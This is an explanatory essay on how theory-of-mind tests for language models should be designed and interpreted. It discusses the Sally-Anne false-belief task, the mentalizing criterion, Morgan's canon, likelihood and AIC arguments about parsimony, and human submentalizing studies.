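# The Mentalizing Criterion and the Parsimony Principle in Theory-of-Mind Tests of Language Models

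## What a theory-of-mind test must show

Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists have tested for it in chimpanzees, infants, schoolchildren and adults since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of test to large language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. The models often answer correctly, but they could do so without mentalizing, and two rules address that problem. Under the mentalizing criterion, a theory-of-mind test is valid only if lower-level processes, such as recall or word association, cannot account for success on it. Under the parsimony principle, anyone interpreting the results should prefer a simpler explanation to a more complex one if the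 simpler one suffices.

### The Sally-Anne story

The best-known test uses a brief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. The test-taker must say where she will look for it.

In a false-belief task, a character's belief differs from reality, and the respondent must say what the character thinks or will do. For example, Sally puts a marble in a basket. After she leaves, Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket when she returns, because she still believes that the marble is there. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) compares autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome on a test of this kind.

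*True Belief Belies False Belief* (Hedger and Fabricius, 2011) retells the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument for why the belief in a theory-of-mind test must be false. In the 1978 study that introduced the term "theory of mind", chimpanzees saw a person reaching for bananas that hung from the ceiling, and often predicted that the person would fetch a box to stand on. They may have understood what the person wanted, or they may only have learned which actions usually follow which situations. Dennett proposed giving the agent a false belief, so that the right prediction is an action that will not work. Someone who merely associates familiar situations with successful outcomes will then predict the wrong action. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used this idea in the first false-belief task for children, about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard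 to another while he is out. Children under four tend to say he will look in the cupboard where the chocolate really is.

A true-belief control is a matched version of the story in which the character knows the facts. Here, Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer becomes the box. The control reveals very little on its own, because a child who ignores Sally and just says where the marble is will also get it right. Dennett thought such tasks were too easy to be interesting. But the control is useful alongside the original story, because a respondent who says "basket" both times has not been following what Sally believes.

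### Non-merging and mentalizing

*What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (Quesque and Rossetti, 2020), a review of the classic tests in psychology, concluded that most of them do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state at all. In one test, for example, people look at photographs of eyes and choose, from four words, the one that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024), Quesque and Rossetti consider this a perceptual task, in which people recognize a pattern and categorize it. False-belief tasks do better on the same analysis.

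François Quesque told The Transmitter, in *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*, that researchers had been using the same terms for different things and different terms for the same thing. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) proposed a shared set of terms, in which "mentalizing" names the ability to attribute mental states and "theory of mind" names a person's everyday theory of how minds work. They separated the two because a person either has a theory or lacks it, but can attribute mental states more or less well. Papers on language models have mostly kept the older usage, in which both terms name the ability.

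Quesque and Rossetti set two conditions for a valid test. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. It is a set of test questions about conversations that people leave and rejoin.

The non-merging criterion is that a test must make respondents keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. Suppose someone asks you where your flatmate thinks the TV remote is, and you both think it is on the sofa. You say "on the sofa". You are right, but nobody can tell whether you reported your flatmate's belief or your own. The Sally-Anne story avoids this problem because the child knows the marble is in the box and has to say "basket". Before the criterion had this name, Wimmer and Perner wrote, in an abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, that understanding a wrong belief means representing its wrongness "in relation to one's own knowledge". The true-belief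 control, taken alone, fails the criterion because Sally and the respondent agree about where the marble is.

A theory-of-mind test meets the mentalizing criterion if lower-level processes cannot account for success on it. Kim and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a person laughing and says that the person is joyful, which is closer to telling two pictures apart than to reasoning about a mind.

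A test can meet the non-merging criterion and still fail the mentalizing criterion. If the Sally-Anne story includes the sentence "Sally did not see this, so she thinks the marble is still in the basket," Sally's belief still differs from what the reader knows, so the test meets the non-merging criterion. But the reader can copy the answer from the text without inferring what Sally believes.

Some later restatements of the mentalizing criterion omit its main requirement, that no one could get the answers right without attributing mental states. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, a paper on theory of mind in anxious people, says only that a task "must involve attributing mental states to others". The photographs of eyes meet this much weaker condition, in the sense that the answers are words for mental states.

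### The model has read the whole story

Non-merging is awkward to apply to a language model, because a model given the Sally-Anne story gets all of it, including the part that Sally missed. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, see this "omniscient knowledge" as a defect of many evaluations, because it is hard to tell whether an answer reflects the character's belief or the model's access to the whole story. Kim and colleagues make use of this access. They give the model a full conversation that one character partly missed, so the test questions can target the difference between what the model has and what the character has.

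A child who watches the puppets sees everything too, so omniscience alone cannot be the problem. But the child has her own belief about where the marble is, which an experimenter can check by asking her. It is much less clear that a model has a belief of its own to keep separate from Sally's. Kim and colleagues state that machines have no point of view of their own, and they use the full text of the conversation as a substitute. This is reasonable, but it changes what the criterion tests. The answer "basket" fits the part of the story Sally saw and not where the marble is at the end, but it doesn't show whether the model also held back a view of its own.

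Lombardi and Lenci propose a different repair, in which each simulated character has a separate memory and the model answers for one character at a time, using that character's information. This gives the model something like a limited viewpoint. A model that had read only what Sally saw would say "basket" simply because its text never mentioned the box, so the repair would be useless for the Sally-Anne story as it stands. It helps only when the character the model plays must still work out what someone else believes, as the listener must in their design.

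### A rule for designing tests and a rule for reading results

Authors often state the mentalizing criterion and the parsimony principle together, as if they were one rule. Kim and colleagues require that lower-level processes not account for success, and in the next sentence add that a simpler process that can explain a phenomenon "should always be preferred over a more complex one". Lombardi and Lenci do the same. Other papers state only the mentalizing criterion. *SimpleToM* (2024) states that designers should rule out processes such as associative learning, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) states that no process easier than theory of mind should be able to account for success.

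The mentalizing criterion is a rule for designing tests, and one can apply it to a list of questions before anyone answers them. The parsimony principle is a rule for interpreting the answers when more than one explanation fits them.

The rules also have different consequences. Suppose that a test breaks the design rule because the right answer always shares more words with the story than the wrong answer does. A high score then doesn't show whether the model matched words or reasoned about what the characters believed. Researchers following the design rule would leave that question open and write a better test. Under the reading rule, they would attribute the score to word matching, because that explanation is simpler and sufficient. This is a claim about the model, and it needs an argument beyond the case for careful test design.

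Stating the rules as a pair is also odd. If a test met the design rule perfectly, no lower-level explanation would account for success on it, so there would be none to prefer under the reading rule. Parsimony matters only when a test has fallen short of the design rule, or when nobody knows whether it has.

In practice, nobody quite knows whether a test fully meets the design rule, because the designer would have to exclude every lower-level process, including those no one has thought of. Hedger and Fabricius describe how researchers were at first confident that Dennett's logic had ruled out low-level mechanisms in the false-belief task. But in 2000, William Fabricius and a colleague proposed a low-level mechanism that passes the standard task.

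The same test can meet the design rule for children but not for language models. A four-year-old has probably never heard the story about Sally, whereas a model's training data very likely includes it many times, along with the answer and a discussion of why it is correct. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) therefore considers the possibility that a model matches a question to similar examples from its training, in addition to the usual rival explanations of associative learning and keyword matching.

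### Five explanations of one right answer

If a model reads the Sally-Anne story and answers "basket", there are at least five possible explanations. The table orders them by how much understanding of Sally they attribute to the model, from least to most. This ordering is a synthesis of several literatures, not an established scale. The last column gives the answer each explanation predicts for the true-belief control, where the right answer is "box".

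| Explanation | Route to "basket" in the original story | Answer if Sally had watched the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a known item | The model has read this story with its answer | Basket, unless it has also read the altered version |
| Word association | "Sally", "marble" and "basket" stand close together in the text | Either one, depending on the wording |
| World-state correlation | In stories where a thing moves, the answer is where it was before | Basket |
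| Access rule | People look for a thing where they last saw it | Box |
| Belief combined with desire | Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket | Box |

Word association is the hardest of these to test for. If the control reads "Sally watched Anne put the marble in the box", Sally's name now appears near "box", so a model that relies on association may switch to the right answer by luck and switch back when the sentence is reworded.

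A world-state correlation, in Lombardi and Lenci's phrase, is a regularity that leads directly from the described situation to the right answer without considering anyone's beliefs. Some of these regularities fail the original story. The most obvious one, that people look for an object where it is, gives "box" both times, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. The regularity in the table gives "basket" both times. It would also solve a puzzle that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990, described in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball to the box, and the child must say where the ball will be in the picture. The answer is again the earlier place, even though a photograph has no beliefs.

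Access rules predict what a character will do from what the character saw or was present for, without representing a belief. Different access rules can give different answers on the true-belief control. The rule "people look where they last saw it" gives the right answer in both the false-belief test and the control. Perceptual access reasoning, which Fabricius and his colleague proposed, passes the false-belief test but can fail the control. A child who reasons this way assumes that people don't know about things they cannot see, and that people who don't know get it wrong. When Sally returns after the marble has been moved, she cannot see it, so the child expects her to look in the wrong place. With only two containers, the wrong place is the basket, and the child passes. If Sally instead watches the move, goes out and comes back, she still cannot see the marble, so the child again says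 "basket" and this time fails. If Sally never leaves the room, the same child gives the right answer, so the result depends on how the experimenter words the control.

Some children seem to reason this way. Hedger and Fabricius report a study that used a sponge that looked like a rock instead of a hidden object. Among children aged about five and a half, 25% passed the false-belief version but failed the true-belief one, and 58% passed both.

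The highest-level explanation is the one the test's designers had in mind. Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where Sally will look requires attributing to her both a desire for the marble and a belief about its location. In Montgomery and colleagues' account, what Sally saw produces her belief, her desire leads her to search, and her belief determines where she searches. The same two attributions also predict that she will be surprised and disappointed when she finds the basket empty, which the rule "people look where they last saw it" does not predict.

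However, this rung and the "last saw it" rule give the same answer about where Sally will look in both versions of the story. The Sally-Anne pair therefore cannot separate them, and it is not obvious that only one of them counts as mentalizing. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) develops a refined access rule. A person "registers" an object at the place where she most recently encountered it, and will act as if the object were there. Registration can be incorrect, as a belief can be false, and tracking it is enough to pass some false-belief tasks. But registration is only a relation between a person, an object and a place, so nobody can register a thing that never existed, though people can have beliefs about such things. Butterfill and Apperly compare tracking beliefs through registration to avoiding poisonous food by its smell, which lets someone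 track toxicity, within limits, without a concept of a toxin.

Butterfill and Apperly say that whether tracking registrations counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Some researchers require that one represent another's representations as such, and a registration is not a representation. Others require only that one ascribe some inner state that stands between what happens to a person and what the person does, and that plays part of the role of a mental state. Registration meets that definition. Perceptual access reasoning is also a borderline case, since a child who uses it attributes ignorance to Sally but never a belief. The definition therefore decides whether the Sally-Anne story, the most famous test in the field, meets the mentalizing criterion. The story fails the criterion, even with its control, if access rules are lower-level processes. If they are a modest kind of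 mentalizing, they are no objection to the test, but it must still exclude recall, word association and world-state correlation.

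## The argument for preferring the simpler explanation, and its limits

A researcher who attributes a model's right answers to word matching because it is simpler than mentalizing needs some reason to expect simpler explanations to be true. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for such a reason for more than a century, mostly in debates about animals. The reasons they found hold only in some cases, and in some of those they favour mentalizing.

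### Morgan's canon

The British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wanted to make the study of animal minds more rigorous. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), he told researchers never to credit an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it, a rule psychologists call Morgan's canon. His own dog first opened a gate by accident, lifting the latch with its head, and only later made a habit of it, as Halina (2026) notes in *Morgan's Canon*. Someone who saw only the habit might think the dog understood latches.

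Morgan used "lower" to mean lower in "the scale of psychological evolution and development". He thought higher faculties had evolved out of lower ones, so some animals have only the lower ones. He also expected evolution to have changed each faculty separately, so an animal might surpass people in one and lack another entirely. He concluded that researchers should not assume a species has a given faculty without good reason, since any species may never have evolved it.

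Morgan discussed simplicity as an objection to his canon, since it is often simpler to suppose that an animal worked something out than to trace a long history of trial and error. He replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages, but geologists reject it. Many later readers nonetheless took the canon for a preference for simple explanations, and Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, calls the canon perhaps the most misrepresented statement in the history of comparative psychology. Morgan also allowed an exception to the canon: researchers may explain a particular action by a higher process if they already have independent evidence that the animal uses that process.

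Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's argument for the canon, which philosophers have generally thought fatally flawed. They say the argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions hold, a behaviour that the lower faculty already produces is not evidence that the higher one evolved, because the higher one would have brought no new advantage there.

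This argument is much weaker for language models. Training adjusts a network to predict text better, so, as with natural selection, an ability that never helps is unlikely to develop. But the text includes novels, court reports and family quarrels as well as Sally-Anne stories, and tracking beliefs might help a model predict how a novel continues. So even if a shortcut is enough to pass the test, that is little evidence that training produced only the shortcut.

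### What counts as simpler

According to Halina, most people now read the canon as a parsimony principle, but they disagree about what to count. Some favour the hypothesis with the fewest cognitive processes. Others favour the one requiring the fewest evolutionary changes. Still others rank the processes in a hierarchy, with associative learning below abilities such as imagination and theory of mind.

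Which explanation is simpler can depend on whether we count evolutionary changes or cognitive processes. Humans reason about causes, and chimpanzees are our close relatives, so supposing that chimpanzees reason about causes too may require one fewer evolutionary change. But it also adds a process to the associative learning that they certainly have.

The problem is worse for a language model that answers "basket". Language models have no family tree like those biologists use, so there are no evolutionary changes to count. The hierarchy places word association below mentalizing by stipulation, which doesn't explain why the lower process is more likely. Counting processes works, but the result depends on how many tests one wants to explain. For the Sally-Anne story alone, one shortcut is enough, so there is no need to add mentalizing. Explaining fifty different tests may require a dozen shortcuts,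 whereas a single ability to track beliefs would be enough.

The same thing happened in the dispute over whether chimpanzees attribute mental states. *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (Sober, 2018) describes how one side preferred mind-reading because that single hypothesis unified many different observations. The other side preferred rules about behaviour because they explained each observation without crediting chimpanzees with beliefs about others' minds. Both sides used Ockham's razor, the general preference for simple theories, and reached opposite conclusions. *Simplicity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines two of the qualities at stake. A theory is parsimonious if it postulates few kinds of things, and elegant if its basic principles are few and concise.

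### Silence and denial

Researchers who agree on which explanation is simpler can still apply the razor in two ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on Ockham's razor calls these the "razor of silence" and the "razor of denial". Suppose word matching is enough to explain a model's score. A researcher using the razor of silence concludes that the model matches words and takes no position on whether it also tracks beliefs. One using the razor of denial also concludes that it does not track beliefs.

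A statement is always at least as probable as the same statement with something added. Saying only that a model matches words is therefore at least as probable as saying that it matches words and tracks beliefs. But "and does not track beliefs" is also an addition, so denying that the model tracks beliefs can be less probable than affirming it. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a model matches words, made up of a 50% chance that it does so while also tracking beliefs and a 30% chance that it does so without tracking them. "It matches words" is then the most probable of the three statements, and "it matches words and does not track beliefs" is the least probable.

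According to the encyclopedia, Morgan meant his canon as a razor of denial. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner used the razor of silence, because he thought psychology could do without claims about inner states. Researchers who study language models seldom make clear which razor they mean. Kim and colleagues require researchers always to prefer a simpler process that can explain the result. A cautious reader could take this as the razor of silence, which would mean making no claim about mentalizing. But readers can easily go further and conclude that the model does not mentalize, which parsimony alone cannot justify.

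### When the evidence favours the simpler hypothesis

The philosopher Elliott Sober defends parsimony case by case. In *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (2002), he allowed that simplicity might have no global justification. His 2018 paper describes three ways simplicity can still bear on what is true. One, which he thinks little of, is to assume that simple theories are more probable before any evidence comes in. The other two concern how well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence and how well it predicts new data.

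For the evidence, Sober relies on the law of likelihood. Evidence E favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 exactly when E is more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true:

Pr(E | H1) > Pr(E | H2)

A hypothesis with fewer causes sometimes does better by this standard. Suppose a model reads many stories like Sally's and answers two questions about each: where Sally will look, and whether what she finds will surprise her. It gets each question right 80% of the time. If two rules that fail independently produce the answers, both answers will be wrong in 4% of the stories. If a single judgment about Sally's belief produces both answers, a mistake in that judgment can make both wrong, which could happen in up to 20% of the stories. Finding both answers wrong in 19 out of 100 stories would strongly favour a single cause.

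The argument does not assume in advance that single causes are more common. The review of Sober's *Ockham's Razors* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes this point to defend the method against the charge of circularity, but adds that the method's premises are only as plausible as the particular case makes them. Sober himself describes other assumptions under which separate causes have the higher likelihood. Evidence for a common cause also does not show what that cause is. A model that sometimes loses track of who left the room would also get both questions wrong together, whether or not it attributes beliefs to anyone.

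### Nine right answers out of ten

The law of likelihood also shows when a preference for the simpler explanation rests only on prior opinion. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model uses the shortcut "answer with the earlier place", and the other is that it works out what the character believes. If either procedure errs one time in ten, both hypotheses predict 90% correct answers on false-belief items. Any score is then equally probable under both, however many items are tested. A researcher who still prefers the shortcut is relying entirely on how plausible it seemed beforehand.

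Now give the model ten true-belief controls, in which the character watches the object move. The shortcut still leads to the earlier place, which is now wrong, so it predicts only 10% correct answers, all of them slips. Mentalizing still predicts 90%. Each right answer is therefore nine times as probable under mentalizing, and each wrong answer is nine times as probable under the shortcut. If the model gets nine right and one wrong, the ratio in favour of mentalizing is:

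9⁹ × 1/9 = 9⁸ = 43,046,721

That is about 43 million to one. Someone who first thought the shortcut a million times more plausible than mentalizing should now think mentalizing about 43 times more plausible.

The calculation treats the ten answers as independent. If the items are copies of one template with the names changed, the model may get them right or wrong for the same reason each time, and ten answers could provide little more evidence than one. The ratio would then be closer to nine to one.

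A more important limit is that the 43 million applies to one shortcut. The same nine right answers have very different weight against other explanations:

| Rival to mentalizing | Right answers it predicts on the controls | Probability of exactly nine out of ten | Ratio in favour of mentalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer with the earlier place" | 10% | 0.000000009 | 43 million to 1 |
| Word association that goes either way | 50% | 0.0098 | 40 to 1 |
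| Some shortcut or other, with every success rate equally likely | Anything from 0 to 100% | 0.091 | 4.3 to 1 |
| "People look where they last saw it" | 90% | 0.39 | 1 to 1 |

The access rule in the last row ties with mentalizing because it gives the same answers on these items. The row above it represents a sceptic who says that the model must be using some shortcut but won't say which. That position is hard to refute because it allows for any score. But it spreads its probability over every possible score, so it gives a fairly low probability to the observed one and loses to a hypothesis that predicted a high score. The vaguer hypothesis is less parsimonious here, although the process it proposes is supposedly lower.

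### A belief model against six heuristics

Sober's other main defence of parsimony concerns prediction. A researcher can write an explanation as a statistical model, with some adjustable parameters, and choose the settings that best fit a set of responses. Adding parameters makes the fit closer, but part of the improvement comes from fitting accidents in the data that won't happen again. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to correct for this, now known as the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

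AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, L is the probability of the data under the model's best settings, and ln is the natural logarithm. A lower AIC is better. With plenty of data, ln L overstates how well the fitted model will do on new data of the same kind by about k on average. Subtracting k corrects for this, and multiplying by −2 is a convention. An extra parameter improves the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, which makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

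Suppose a language model has answered 200 questions about stories, and two researchers try to explain its mix of right and wrong answers. The first uses a belief model, which computes what each character believes and has two adjustable parameters: how often the language model slips, and how strongly the object's real location biases its answers. The second uses six heuristics, each with an adjustable weight. They favour the object's earlier location, the place the story mentions most often, the place it mentions last, the usual place for such an object, the answer that shares the most words with the question, and the first option listed.

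| Explanation | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief model | 2 | −100 | 4 + 200 = 204 |
| Six heuristics | 6 | −98 | 12 + 196 = 208 |

The heuristics fit better, making the data about seven times as probable as the belief model does. But they need four more parameters, and to offset that penalty under AIC they would have to make the data about 55 times as probable. The belief model therefore has the lower AIC and should predict the next 200 answers better. Each heuristic is a lower-level process than tracking beliefs, but together they form a more complex explanation.

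AIC has no general bias toward mentalizing, though. If a single shortcut with one adjustable rate of slips fitted as well as the belief model, it would have an AIC of 202 and would beat the belief model. Which explanation AIC favors depends on how many shortcuts a researcher needs to cover the same answers.

A better AIC score also doesn't show that a language model contains anything like a belief attribution, because AIC estimates how well an explanation will predict. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's use of model selection fails to answer the "logical problem": animals learn about other minds only through behaviour, so a rule about the behaviour might always account for what they do equally well. *Sober as a Judge* (2016) raises a different worry, about justifying parsimony by how well methods like AIC perform as data accumulate,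 and Sober has replied to it. This worry has some practical relevance to theory-of-mind tests, which may contain only a few dozen meaningfully different items.

### Objections to preferring the simpler explanation

Some critics accept simplicity as a guide to inventing hypotheses but not as a reason to accept them. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris lists nine definitions of a simple cognitive process from the literature on animals, several of which contradict each other. For example, associative learning is simple if "simple" means common, but theory of mind may be simpler if it means needing the least experience, because an animal that understands what others want and believe can predict their behaviour after much less learning. Voudouris sees no good reason to think that being simple by any of these definitions makes a hypothesis more likely to be true, so he objects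 to accepting simple hypotheses on weaker evidence.

Looking for simpler hypotheses is still a useful habit. In a survey of 220 comparative psychologists that Voudouris cites, about half found Morgan's canon, or the related division between associative and cognitive processes, useful for designing control experiments. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model predicts that Anne will look in the kitchen. It may have worked out what Anne believes, or it may only have learned that forks are usually in kitchens. Once someone has thought of the simpler explanation, it is easy to write a control in which the fork starts in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen.

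This objection seems right about rankings of mental processes. It undermines the use of parsimony to break a tie when two explanations predict the same answers and one merely seems more modest. It doesn't affect the mentalizing criterion, since a test designer has to think of possible shortcuts but need not believe that the model uses them. It also doesn't affect Sober's two arguments, because a researcher can calculate likelihoods and count parameters without deciding which process is lower.

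Critics also object that wrongly denying an ability is as much a mistake as wrongly granting one. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, summarizes the philosopher Starzak's argument against the canon, which is that no ranking of mental processes gives a reason to prefer explanations from its lower end. Mercado compares this to ranking people by beauty, which gives no reason to think the ugly ones are inherently better. He also warns that following the canon strictly could lead researchers to systematically underestimate animals. Starzak would instead prefer whichever explanation has more evidence. Mercado replies that evidence about animal minds usually fits several explanations equally well, so this advice often leaves the question open.

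Morgan had faced a milder version of the complaint, that his canon was ungenerous to animals. He answered that judging a neighbour harshly does a social wrong, while judging an animal's faculties harshly has hardly any such consequences. That answer works less well for language models, because either mistake could do harm. People who overestimate a model may trust it with conversations it will handle badly, and people who underestimate one may overlook its ability to mislead them. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer might want the strictest possible tests for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm, but they want different tests for scientific understanding. This distinction seems right, because the harm a mistake could do affects how cautious someone should be when acting on an uncertain explanation, but doesn't make the explanation any more or less probable.

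It is also unclear what "lower" would mean for a trained network. Morgan's scale was evolutionary, and four of the nine definitions that Voudouris lists rest on biology, such as how recently a process evolved or how much energy it uses. Energy use doesn't help to rank a network's processes, because a standard language model uses roughly the same amount of computation to produce a word whether it is recalling a famous story or working through a new one. A reasoning model can use more by writing more steps, but those steps may be padding. The amount of learning doesn't help either, because every process came out of the same training run.

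Halina suggests a more modest use of the canon that avoids this difficulty. If researchers know that a species is capable of associative learning, they have good reason to rule out associative explanations first. The same reasoning applies to language models. Hu and colleagues cite studies showing that models are highly sensitive to the statistical patterns of their training text, so researchers have good reason to consider recall and word association early, without needing to rank processes. By the same standard, evidence that a model tracks beliefs elsewhere would make mentalizing a more serious candidate on a new test. Morgan already allowed for this in his exception for independent evidence.

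The last objection is that complex models often predict better than simple ones. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple model helps only if its simplifying assumptions are roughly correct. It is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, but unreasonable to assume that aspirin has no side effects. A model that leaves out something important cannot learn it from any amount of data.

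They also describe a surprising result called double descent. Suppose some data follow a polynomial of degree three, with random noise added. A straight line predicts badly because it misses the curve, a polynomial of degree three predicts well, and one of degree twenty predicts badly because it fits the noise. A polynomial of degree one thousand predicts well again, although the traditional view is that it should do even worse. The usual fitting methods seem to favor smooth solutions, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how flexible the fitted model is.

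Double descent is a good reason not to judge a language model by its billions of parameters, but k in the AIC example counts the parameters in a researcher's description of the model's answers. That description has only a handful of parameters and is fitted to a couple of hundred answers, so the ordinary penalty for extra parameters is still reasonable. The point about wrong assumptions is a stronger objection to preferring the simpler explanation. If a language model tracks beliefs in short stories and falls back on heuristics in long ones, both explanations in the example are wrong, and a larger explanation that combined them might predict the answers better than either. Dubova and colleagues suggest that researchers can start with a complex model that captures the structure in the data and then compress it into a simpler one.

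They also separate two kinds of parsimony, which helps to explain why the belief model won. A model can have few components, or it can be inflexible, meaning that it allows for few patterns in the data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and matter, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. An explanation in terms of belief and desire is similar, on a smaller scale. It postulates a belief, a desire and a link from both to action, which is more than any one heuristic needs. But once the story has established what Sally saw and wants, very little in the explanation can be adjusted.

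### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over theory of mind in language models comes from confusing the claim that a model gives the same answers as people with the claim that it reaches them by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table can give the same answers as someone who multiplies. Adding each problem it misses to the table will raise its score without changing its method.

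Their other example is the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the forehead rather than the reflection is supposed to show self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass. It would be silly to conclude that the robot recognizes itself, or that the test reveals nothing about children, who presumably don't work that way.

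The red-dot rule explains why the robot behaves like a child in front of a mirror, so it is a rival only to the claim that the robot recognizes itself. Lower-level explanations of theory-of-mind scores work the same way. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Evidence that GPT-4 used a shortcut would not make that figure wrong, but it could contradict the further claim that GPT-4 solved the tasks by working out what the characters believed.

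Claims about a model's answers are vulnerable when they go beyond the items tested. A model that always answers with the object's earlier location matches people on false-belief items but will not match them on true-belief controls. The shortcut explanation only predicts this mismatch, though, and researchers can test the prediction by collecting new answers, without settling how the model works. Hu and colleagues think the difference between matching people's answers and matching their computation explains why the published evidence looks so contradictory. Most of the favourable studies show that models match human answers, while most of the unfavourable ones use altered items to argue that the computation is different, so both can be right.

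Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation, but they point out that psychologists disagree about what the human computation is. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go more directly from visible features to a mental state. Matching the human computation is therefore different from mentalizing. A model could mentalize without computing as people do if it represented what Sally believes in a way that no human does. Conversely, a model that relies on an access rule might be doing what many people do when they read a simple story. A lower-level explanation always challenges the claim that a model mentalizes, but it challenges the claim that the model computes as people do only if people mentalize on the same task.

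## Lower-level explanations of success in people and animals

Long before researchers gave language models theory-of-mind tests, psychologists suspected that people and animals were passing some of these tests by simpler means than mentalizing. A few tested this experimentally by naming a particular process and working out where its predictions would differ from those of mentalizing.

### Submentalizing

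Adults can reason about beliefs when someone asks them to. Many psychologists think adults also do it within a fraction of a second and without intending to, which they call implicit mentalizing. Heyes (2014), in *Submentalizing*, reviewed the five leading sources of evidence for this and argued that ordinary processes of attention and memory could produce all the results. She calls such processes "submentalizing" when they produce behaviour that looks as if it came from thinking about mental states. They work on objects as well as people, and some occur in pigeons.

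| Task | What people seem to do automatically | Heyes's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting dots in a room with a human figure | Work out what the figure sees | The figure's front draws attention to one side |
| Sharing a button-pressing task with a partner | Represent the partner's intention | A partner on the left makes people think of their own button as the right-hand one |
| Locating a dot beside a moving triangle | Take the triangle's point of view | People register which side of the triangle the dot is on, as they would for a car |
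| Spotting a ball that a cartoon Smurf has also seen | Track the Smurf's belief | The Smurf's return disrupts memory of the ball's last move |
| Watching someone about to reach for a toy | Anticipate a reach based on a false belief | The person's turning head distracts viewers, who miss what happens to the toy |

The dot task is the most thoroughly studied example. A picture shows a human figure, the avatar, facing one wall of a room, with dots on the wall in front of it, behind it, or both. Participants say as fast as they can whether the total number of dots matches a digit they have just seen. The avatar is irrelevant to the task, but people answer more slowly when some of the dots are behind it. On the mentalizing account, they compute how many dots the avatar can see, and that number conflicts with the number they see themselves. Heyes thinks the avatar directs their attention as a signpost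 would. They register the number of dots on the side it faces, and that number conflicts with the total whether or not they think about what the avatar sees.

Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues tested this in *Avatars and Arrows* by replacing the avatar with an arrow of the same height, area and colours. Half of the 28 adults started with the avatar and half with the arrow. In these first rounds, the delay was 77 milliseconds with the avatar and 79 with the arrow. The two delays were less similar in the second round. In an analysis that included some of the "no" answers, the arrow's delay was 55 milliseconds for people who saw arrows first and only 13 for people who saw them second, while the avatar's delay fell much less, from 47 to 35.

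A defender of implicit mentalizing could say that people automatically treat arrows as able to see. Heyes replies that if implicit mentalizing can apply to anything, no experiment could count against it. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in an article also called *Submentalizing*, strengthen this reply by reporting that even the direction of a desk fan can produce the effect. But the arrow control shows only that a shift of attention is enough to cause the delay. People might still compute what the avatar sees when one is present.

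Tiziana Furlanetto and colleagues, including two of the dot task's inventors, therefore kept the avatar but changed what it could see. Their 18 participants tried on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, and then did the task with the avatar wearing one pair or the other. The delay appeared only when the avatar wore the transparent goggles. The avatar faced the same way with either pair, so attention alone should have produced the same delay.

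Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, repeated the experiment with 57 adults and did not find this. On trials where people answered for themselves, the data were about 13 times as likely if the type of goggles had no effect on the delay as if it had one. In a version where people never had to answer for the avatar, the delay was longer with the opaque goggles (49 milliseconds) than with the transparent ones (22 milliseconds).

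Conway and colleagues also built two telescopes with clear lenses. When people looked through one of them, the dots vanished but the wall behind stayed visible. In a test of 43 adults, the delay appeared whichever telescope the avatar was looking through, and also when an arrow replaced the avatar. Only 21 participants passed a strict check that they had understood and remembered how the telescopes differed, but their delays didn't depend on the telescope either.

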